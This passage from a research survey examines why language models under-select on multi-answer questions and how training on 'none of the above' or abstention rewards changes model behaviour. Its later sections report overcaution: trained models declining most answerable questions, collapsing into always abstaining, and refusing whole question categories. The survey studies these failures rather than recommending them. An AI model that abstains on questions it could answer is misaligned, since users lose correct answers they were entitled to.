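| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 1.48 |
| Phi3-7B | 3.0% | 87.3% | 35.7% | −2.33 | 2.35 |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 1.44 |

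Of the 27 models, 25 selected too few options on average, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct options. It was 0.09 options per question on news, where questions had 2.36 correct options on average, and 1.71 on biomedicine, where they had 5.67. The researchers suspect this happens because developers mostly train and test models on questions with one right answer.

Llama 3.1 70B fits that explanation, but GPT-4.1 does not. GPT-4.1's two count scores imply that it selected about 0.41 options too many and 0.45 too few per question, so its errors nearly cancelled out. It seems to have trouble judging how many options are correct, and little preference for a small number. The growing shortfall is also weak evidence for the explanation, because a model that always selected three options would show it too, picking one too many when two are correct and three too few when six are.

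Telling three models how many options were correct raised their average exact match from 33.0% to 54.0%. Splitting each question into several questions with one correct option each raised it to 45.5%, even though a model had to get every part right. Asking the models to examine each option in turn didn't help, and they selected even fewer options. So the models can often identify individual correct options but fail to select the right number of them.

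### Avoiding certain letters

*SATA-BENCH* also measures unselection bias, a tendency to avoid certain option letters even when they are correct. Let pᵢ be the share of questions on which letter i is correct and qᵢ the share on which the model selects it. The score, called selection probability divergence, is

SPD = Σ (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The score is zero if the model selects every letter as often as that letter is correct. A letter that is correct on 30% of questions but selected on 15% adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. GPT-4.1 scored 0.13 and Phi3-7B scored 23.2.

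This score reflects count bias as well as any dislike of particular letters. A model that selected all 15 letters half as often as it should would score 5.2 without favouring any of them, so much of a high score may be count bias. Recall for each letter is more informative. Gemini 2.5 had the lowest SPD, but its recall for the letter M was 6.3 points below its average. The researchers note that an option's position could also cause such differences.

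### Choice Funnel

The researchers propose a method called Choice Funnel for selecting several options with small open models:

1. Read the probability that the model gives to each option's letter as the start of its reply.
2. Correct these probabilities for the model's preference for certain letters, which the method estimates by moving the options around on 10% of the questions.
3. Add the most likely option to the answer and remove it from the list.
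4. After the first selection, add "None of the above" to the list.
5. Repeat until the model picks "None of the above" or gives the option it picks a probability above 90%.

The 90% rule works on the idea that correct options split the probability between them, so a very high probability suggests that only one is left. (The paper's main text describes this rule the other way round, but its pseudocode and its explanation of the idea both match step 5.)

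The researchers compared Choice Funnel with three simpler methods. One selects every option whose initial probability is above a cut-off, and another does the same after correcting for letter preferences. That correction lowered exact match for every model, so the table leaves it out. The remaining method asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The table also includes Choice Funnel without the 90% rule:

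| Model | Method | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B | Cut-off | 3.0% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| | Yes or no | 25.5% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| | Choice Funnel | 29.3% | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| | Without the 90% rule | 29.2% | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cut-off | 13.8% | 80.3% | 47.4% |
| | Yes or no | 14.9% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| | Choice Funnel | 19.9% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| | Without the 90% rule | 19.5% | 69.2% | 85.8% |

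Choice Funnel scored higher on exact match than all three simpler methods on all seven models tested, and it ran the model about 64% fewer times than the yes-or-no method.

The table also casts doubt on the small models' count bias. The benchmark's main results for these seven models, including Phi3-7B's shortfall of 2.33 options, come from the cut-off method. With other methods, the same models select many more options. An 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 45.8% with the cut-off. When it answered yes or no for each option, its recall was 89.5% and its precision 40.3%. Its count was then off by 5.7 options per question, compared with about 5.9 if it had selected every option. The same model can therefore appear biased toward selecting very few options or nearly all of them, depending on how researchers extract its selections.

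Choice Funnel would also select a wrong option on every item with no correct option, because it adds "None of the above" to the list only after the first selection. Offering "None of the above" from the start might fix this, but *SATA-BENCH* has no items that could test the change.

### Only false statements

*Bridging AI and Carbon Capture* (Sarkar and Saha, 2025) tests models on ionic liquids, salts with low melting points that can absorb carbon dioxide. An expert wrote 74 claims, and the models had to select every listed statement that followed from a claim. Some lists had no correct statement. Each claim appeared in 20 versions with 5, 7, 10 or 15 statements, for 5,920 items.

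In six of the versions, every statement was false and the right answer was a "none" choice. Some of the false statements were absurd, such as one saying that ionic liquids fall into two categories "only while recharging batteries". Others took expert knowledge to reject. The median F1 scores for three small open models were:

| Statements on the list | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
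| Some correct, with random wrong ones | 49.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 |
| All false, common sense is enough | 9.0 | 30.0 | 1.5 |
| All false, some science needed | 2.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| All false, expert knowledge needed | 3.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |

A lack of expert knowledge can't explain the scores on statements that common sense should rule out. But Sarkar and Saha did not control where the "none" choice appeared, and they suspect that its position affected the results.

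Their lists with correct statements are better for comparing the two explanations. As the number of wrong statements grew, precision fell for all three models, but recall stayed about the same for Llama and Mistral. A model looking for one answer would sometimes have picked a wrong statement instead of a right one, which would have lowered its recall too. Llama and Mistral seem to have picked wrong statements in addition to the right ones, as a model that selects too readily would. But Gemma's recall fell, which Sarkar and Saha attribute to its reliance on similar wording.

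### Saying that none or several may be right

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, tested five models on 150 questions with one correct option, 150 with none and 150 with several. A detailed prompt explained how to reply in each case, including "No correct answer" if nothing was right. A vague prompt only asked for "the option number(s)". The percentages of exactly correct replies include:

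| Model | Prompt | One correct | None correct | Several correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | detailed | 89.3 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| | vague | 93.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | detailed | 84.9 | 18.2 | 2.9 |
| | vague | 90.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | detailed | 12.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| | vague | 88.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Telling the models that there might be no correct answer helped GPT-4o and Gemini reject lists with no correct option, but slightly lowered their scores on ordinary questions. Claude's score on ordinary questions fell sharply. A stronger hint, that most questions of this type have one correct option or none, raised GPT-4o's score on questions with no correct option to 48.7%. With the same hint, GPT-3.5 rejected every list with no correct option but correctly answered only 11.3% of the questions with one correct option.

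The scores in the last column are suspiciously low, so they may not support the one-answer explanation as strongly as they appear to. The questions with several correct options come from MultiRC, which also supplied the reading questions in *SATA-BENCH*, where GPT-4o had an exact match of 39.5% across all subjects. On the MultiRC questions here, GPT-4o still scored zero when the prompt included a solved example with two correct options. Yet GPT-4o named several options in 19.8% of its replies and Claude in 41.8%, although only a third of the questions had several correct options. A scoring or labelling fault therefore seems quite possible.

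It is also unclear how Ling and colleagues made the no-answer items. They say in one place that they removed the correct option, and in another that they replaced it with "all other options are false", which would itself be correct.

### One answer or at least one

To look for a mechanism, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, tracked Llama 3's probabilities as it listed labels, such as the emotions in a tweet. At each step, the model tended to give one label nearly all the probability, even when it went on to name another. Fine-tuning strengthened this tendency. The share of replies with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt, and Ma and colleagues infer that training had mostly used single-label formats. If so, the tendency to answer with one label is easy to change, since ten examples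 were enough to shift it.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports a similar concentration in Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which return a probability for each option. One question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the models must choose the passages that support the answer. Of the ten passages, one gives Sharapova's birth date and another gives Rubin's. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability above 0.9 and Sharapova's a probability below 0.1.

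A correct option could get a low probability because another correct option was on the list. On lists with two correct tools, Jev gave the lower-ranked one an average probability of 0.11, which rose to 0.71 when the researcher removed the other. The three models also gave unequal probabilities to five identical copies of a correct option, with an average gap of 17 to 79 percentage points between the highest and the lowest. A probability cut-off can therefore miss correct options that the model ranked above every wrong one, which may have happened with the small models in *SATA-BENCH*.

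Not all models that write out their answers select too few options. *TCMQA* (2026) has 2,386 questions on traditional Chinese medicine that each have several correct options, 3.50 on average. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct named 3.40 options on average, with precision and recall both above 90%. Gemma-3-12B named too many, at 3.82. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-270M named too few, at 1.84 and 0.90.

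Newer models still do poorly on these questions. In *MMDM* (2026), the best exact-match score on 523 questions with several correct options was 36.9%. In *AbductionBench* (2026), every model was less accurate when it could choose several explanations for some evidence than when it had to choose one. Accuracy fell by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 28 for a 2B version of Qwen. The paper suggests that small models can rank the explanations but have no reliable confidence in each one, which is close to the idea that models pick the least wrong option.

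An expectation of at least one correct answer fits this evidence better than a strict expectation of exactly one. Both would explain why models select options when none is correct, but a strict expectation of one would also lead them to select too few when several are correct. GPT-4.1 instead selects about the right number on average, and Llama and Mistral add wrong statements to right ones.

The support for this weaker version is mostly indirect, because the studies use different models, tasks and ways of extracting selections. *SATA-BENCH* also tells models that at least two options are correct, so it can't show how many they would select without that information. A direct test would give the same models versions of each question with zero, one, two and more correct options, using a prompt that allows any number of selections. It would report precision, recall and the number of options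 selected for each version.

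## Training models to select nothing

If language models answer as though every list contains a correct option, an obvious remedy is to train them on lists that contain none. This usually makes them reject more lists, sometimes including lists that contain the right answer. Another approach rewards models for saying "I don't know". Most of that work uses questions that have an answer but that the model may be unable to answer, so this training may not help when the answer is missing from the list.

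### Drawing a list from the other labels

The simplest recipe comes from Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. In their system, a small classifier suggests the three most likely intents for a customer's message. When the classifier seems unsure, Llama 3.1 8B picks one of the three or replies that the message is out of scope. The recipe for training Llama needs only ordinary labelled messages, with no real out-of-scope requests:

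1. Take a message and its correct intent.
2. Get the classifier's three most likely intents. Save the message with this list, and the correct intent as the target reply.
3. Draw three intents at random from all the incorrect ones. Save the same message with this list, and "out of scope" as the target reply.
4. Do this for every message, then train Llama on both kinds of example.

Suppose a customer asks a mattress shop "Where is my order?", a message with the intent Order status. The first training example might list Order status, Late delivery and Cancel order, with the target Order status. The second might list Warranty, Mattress sizes and Pay by instalments, with the target "out of scope". Because the message is the same in both, Llama has to use the list to get both right.

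Zaera and colleagues used only five messages per intent to build about 420 training examples for the 42 intents in their company's data. In a test on real customer messages where Llama decided every case, training cut its false selection rate from 59.7% to 30.2% and raised its accuracy on in-scope messages from 76.8% to 85.6%.

About half of the messages Llama rejected were in scope, both before and after training. Since it rejected many more messages after training, the figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 77% more in-scope ones. Accuracy on in-scope messages still rose, presumably because Llama also got better at choosing among the intents. On three public datasets, however, in-scope accuracy fell by 0.2, 5.2 and 6.3 points.

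The random lists in step 3 are probably too easy. Three random intents will rarely resemble the message, but in use Llama is always given the classifier's three best guesses. It could learn to reject lists that look random, which would help little when a list is plausible but lacks the right intent. Tests on farm photographs by Ranario and colleagues showed a similar problem. Implausible options made models reject more lists without making them more selective.

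A harder version would replace the correct intent in the classifier's own list with the classifier's fourth guess. But some of these close alternatives might also be correct, so someone would have to check them. Step 2 is also flawed, because the published algorithm doesn't ensure that the classifier's three guesses include the correct intent. When they don't, Llama learns to name an intent that isn't on the list.

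Training a model to decline can also make it call tools too rarely. *When2Call* (2025) reports that pairing tools with unrelated questions taught a small model to decline more often, but the model then made too few calls when it needed a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych found an extreme case in widely used public training data that contains many stock refusals. Training on this data cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one part of the Berkeley benchmark from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals brought it back to 84.8%.

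When Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model on examples whose tools match the request's topic but can't do the job, its average over the whole benchmark also rose slightly, from 68.7 to 70.0. They conclude that a model learns to respond to the particular cue in its training examples, so training on one kind of missing tool doesn't necessarily help with another.

### Training on "None of the above"

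Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on exam questions with a "None of the above" option. They made three versions of each of 4,650 MMLU training questions: the original, one where "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and one where it replaced a wrong answer. Llama generated eight replies to each version, and the researchers kept only questions that produced both right and wrong replies.

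They then compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a correct reply. DPO also uses incorrect replies, which it makes less likely. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on questions without a none-option. To see whether the training carried over, they also tested all three models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy, in percent, was:

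| Test | Version | Baseline | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| | None-option is correct | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| | None-option is wrong | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA | Original | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| | None-option is correct | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| | None-option is wrong | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

(The paper's text gives 52.3% for supervised training when the none-option is correct, but that is the average of the two none-option versions.)

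DPO doubled the model's accuracy on MMLU questions whose answer was "None of the above", without lowering accuracy on the original questions. But accuracy fell by 9.4 points when the none-option was listed but wrong. Tam and colleagues point out that the baseline model had an advantage on these questions because it tended to avoid the none-option and so had one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

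On GPQA, the gain may only reflect a greater tendency to pick the none-option. Suppose the model picks it equally often whether or not the right answer is listed. The baseline model would then pick it 18.2% of the time, and would need to get 47.7% of the remaining questions right to match its actual score of 39.0% when the none-option is wrong. After DPO, the model would pick it 38.9% of the time. With the same 47.7% accuracy on the rest, it would score 0.611 × 47.7 = 29.1%, close to the actual 30.0%.

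On MMLU, a model that picked the none-option 57.7% of the time regardless of the list could score at most 42.3% when that option was wrong, but the DPO model scored 54.7%. So it learned to tell lists with a correct answer from lists without one on MMLU, but there is little sign that this skill carried over to GPQA.

### How the penalty sets the abstention rate

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. By Chow's rule, abstaining then has a higher expected score than answering when p, the probability that the answer is right, is below λ/(1 + λ).

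Imagine 100 questions. The model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 30. If it knows these chances exactly and follows the rule, the expected results are:

| Penalty λ | Answer if p is above | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

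With a penalty of 19, even this ideal model answers no questions. It avoids 40 wrong answers by withholding 60 right ones, which few users would want.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one such trade-off. Moon cites earlier work in which a model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated did so only weakly, while models trained for one penalty each did better.

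Training can make a model abstain more often than is ideal. With a penalty of 4, a model that answers all 100 questions averages 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point per question. The ideal model averages 0.2, and a model that always abstains gets 0. Always abstaining therefore achieves five sixths of the possible improvement, and it is much easier to learn than which questions to answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may then get stuck. Let s be the probability that the model answers, and v the internal number that controls s. In their simplified model, the average reward on a question changes with v at the rate

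s(1 − s) × (p − λ(1 − p))

The second factor is the average reward for answering. When s is close to zero, so is the whole expression. The model then almost never answers, so it gets almost no signal to start answering again, even on questions it would get right. Developers usually add a term to the reward that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull is multiplied by the same factor, s(1 − s).

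A common way of scaling rewards can also erase the effect of the penalty's size. It subtracts the average reward for a group of replies from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong reply scores −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. When answers are this rare, every penalty works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5.

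Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and found that within ten steps it stopped answering questions it could still solve. This test is important because their proofs rely on assumptions that ordinary language models don't fully meet. Their remedy is to make the model always answer and state a confidence c. The model earns a reward for being right, plus a score of 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Software then withholds answers whose confidence is too low. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration and increased the number of questions answered.

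None of these rewards gives the model a point for correctly rejecting a list. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) rewards correct rejection in a task where a model has to locate a described object in a picture. Replying "None" earns 1 point if the object is absent and loses 1 point if it is present. But the untrained model rarely replies "None", so early in training, all its replies to a picture without the object may earn zero. The model then learns nothing from those replies, because none scored better than the others.

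### Rewarding "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset with a fifth option, "I Don't Know". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If abstaining earns r, answering pays when p is above (1 + r)/2. The results on about 100 test questions, in percent, were:

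| Reward r | Answer if p is above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question and Qwen on 41%. Their accuracy before training may explain the difference. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so always answering would average −0.06 points per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. Qwen got 67.5% right, so always answering would average 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining. This fits the account by Che and colleagues, in which a model collapses into abstaining only if answering everything scores worse.

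Even Qwen lost about as many right answers as wrong ones. Training with a reward of 0.3 cut its wrong answers by 17.0 points and its right answers by 17.4, compared with the untrained model, which chose "I Don't Know" 7.3% of the time when that option was available. The reward encourages this because answers with an even chance of being right are well below the threshold of 0.65.

Rewarding abstention did not change how often Granite abstained on open-ended maths problems. Before training, it had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught it to abstain by imitation, replacing the correct answer with "I don't know" either for a random 30% of the training questions or for those it had got wrong.

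With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the second method produced a model that abstained on 44.4% of the maths problems and got 21.3% right. Its average score under the training reward was −0.35 per question, compared with −0.01 for the untrained model when it had to answer. The random method's model scored −0.11, which was also worse than the untrained model. About 60% of the replies in the second method's training data were "I don't know", which Jha and colleagues suspect was too many.

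Every medical question in this study had its correct answer on the list, so every abstention counts as an over-abstention, even where the model was sensible to admit that it didn't know. The experiment can't show whether either model would reject a list without the correct answer.

### Training with a stated threshold

Terven and colleagues also used answerable questions, in this case short trivia questions without options. They gave Qwen3-14B a threshold in the prompt and trained four variants with reinforcement learning, three times each. In all but one variant, a higher threshold lowered the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same amount. They tested the variants at two thresholds not used in training and on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

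The table shows the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong. The last row is the separate component that judges the unchanged model's answers:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained, penalty follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
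| Trained, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Separate component | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning clearly made the model more cautious, but Terven and colleagues could not establish that any variant was reliably better than another. Making the penalty follow the stated threshold helped in two of the three training runs and hurt in the third.

The caution also lowered the share of trivia questions answered correctly, from about 45% for the untrained model to about 22% for the model whose penalty followed the threshold. On NQ-Open, that model declined 90% of the questions and still got nearly half of the rest wrong.

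The threshold also had little effect on how often the trained models answered. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of trivia questions answered by 2.0 percentage points when the penalty followed the threshold and by 2.2 when the penalty was fixed. One possible reason is that training compares replies to the same question. If all eight replies give an answer, the right ones always earn exactly 1 point more than the wrong ones, whatever the threshold is. The threshold affects the comparison only when some of the replies abstain.

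Faulty marking may also have made the model too cautious. The program that assigned rewards accepted only answers that matched a reference list. One person, with ChatGPT's help, reviewed a sample of replies from the tests and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give an error rate, but penalizing right answers during training could teach a model to stop giving them.

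### One problem with a missing fact

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) got much better results from a single arithmetic problem. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the time after the first 16 minutes. Nobody can answer it, so it tests something different from trivia that the model may not know.

The method trains a model to behave as it would if it had been told to abstain when necessary:

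1. Make a frozen copy of the model and give it an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't.
2. Have the original model write 32 replies to the payphone problem without that instruction.
3. At each word or part of a word, compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible continuation.
4. Adjust the original model to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's, and repeat from step 2 until it has had ten updates.

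The measure of disagreement at each step is the reverse KL divergence,

D = Σ s(x) × log(s(x) / t(x))

where s(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the original model and the copy give to continuation x. It is zero when the two agree completely. The method needs no correct answers and no labels.

Li and Gu tested three Qwen3 models on 340 answerable questions and 404 that lacked necessary information. The questions covered maths, history and graduate-level science. The results, in percent, include:

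| Model | Method | Abstained on unanswerable | Right on answerable | Abstained on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| | Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| | Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 47.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 78.7 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
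| | Trained on the payphone problem | 85.9 | 89.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Untrained | 53.5 | 84.7 | 0.3 |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 69.6 | 82.6 | 0.6 |
| | Trained on the payphone problem | 64.1 | 83.8 | 0.3 |

For the two larger models, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by almost 40 points while over-abstention rose by about 3, a far better trade-off than in the trivia experiment. For the smallest model, putting the instruction in the prompt worked better than training.

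The missing fact was essential. When Li and Gu added the first 16 minutes' rate to the problem and trained Qwen3-4B on that version, it abstained on only 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, no better than before training. The problem didn't need to involve arithmetic, since five short prompts without numbers, about unspecified rules or causes, raised the abstention rate to 76.7% on average.

Training seems to have changed how the model responded to missing information more than its ability to notice it. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its reasoning on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions but still answered 135 of those. After training, it identified the problem on 356 and still answered 16 of those. Kirichenko and colleagues also saw reasoning models identify a problem and answer anyway. This failure looks much easier to fix than a failure to notice the problem would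 be.

Whether one training example is enough depends on the example. After training on only the payphone problem, Qwen3-4B handled 86.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 82.8% after training on 1,120 mixed problems. Training on each of six other unanswerable problems gave scores between 66.7% and 83.9%, and two of them barely improved on the untrained model's 66.9%. More updates on the same problem also make the model abstain too often on hard science questions, possibly because it fails to distinguish gaps in its own knowledge from facts missing from the question.

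### Both error rates on new tasks

A model that has learned when to reject a list should make fewer false selections on a new task without also rejecting many more answerable items. The closest available figures come from three of these studies. For the first two, the third column gives the share of no-answer or unanswerable items on which the model failed to abstain:

| Study | Training and test | Failed to abstain | Over-abstention |
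|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, DPO | exam lists with the answer removed, then science lists | 81.8% → 61.1% | not reported |
| Li and Gu, Qwen3-4B | one problem with a missing fact, then maths, history and science | 53.0% → 13.9% | 0.0% → 3.2% |
| Terven and colleagues, penalty follows the threshold | trivia, then NQ-Open | no such items | 42.9% → 90.0% |

Only Tam and colleagues trained models on option lists without a correct answer and then tested them on lists from another benchmark, and the improvement on those lists may come entirely from the models picking the none-option more often. Li and Gu's result is the strongest, but their unanswerable questions lacked information rather than a correct option, and some of the test questions closely resembled the training problem.

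Zaera and colleagues offer some evidence that training with one set of labels helps with another. Llama did about as well on two public datasets after training with a third dataset's intents as after training with their own. All three datasets contain customer messages to chatbots, though, so the transfer was between similar tasks.

None of these studies tests whether learning to say "I don't know" helps a model reject a list without an answer, or the reverse. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides indirect evidence on a similar question. It looked for signs of unanswerability in the internal numbers of six models. Detectors built on one set of maths problems worked on another set, and the same was true of reading questions. Results were much less reliable when a detector built on one kind of task was used on the other, and four of the six models failed a test that the researchers had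 fixed in advance. A model may therefore represent a missing number in a sum differently from a missing fact in a passage, and a missing option could differ from both.

Abstention learned on one task can be too rare or too frequent on another. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tests small components trained to detect when a model lacks the information to answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a component trained on one commonsense task abstained on only 8% of the items that called for it in HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a situation continues. Another, trained on questions about several passages, abstained on 70% of HellaSwag's answerable items. Abstention carried over better with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the component trained on passage questions still scored lower on HellaSwag (68.2%) than the untrained model did when offered a third option (70.2%).

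An average can also hide a model's refusal to answer a whole category of questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied models trained with rewards from a language model judge. On new questions, the judge's influence still showed in how often the trained models answered and which kinds of question they refused, but the models had gained almost none of its knowledge of which answers were right. As few as twelve wrongly rejected answers could make a model refuse an entire category, even though it still answered correctly when refusal was not allowed. The overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal this loss, so the paper recommends counting refusals separately for each kind of question.
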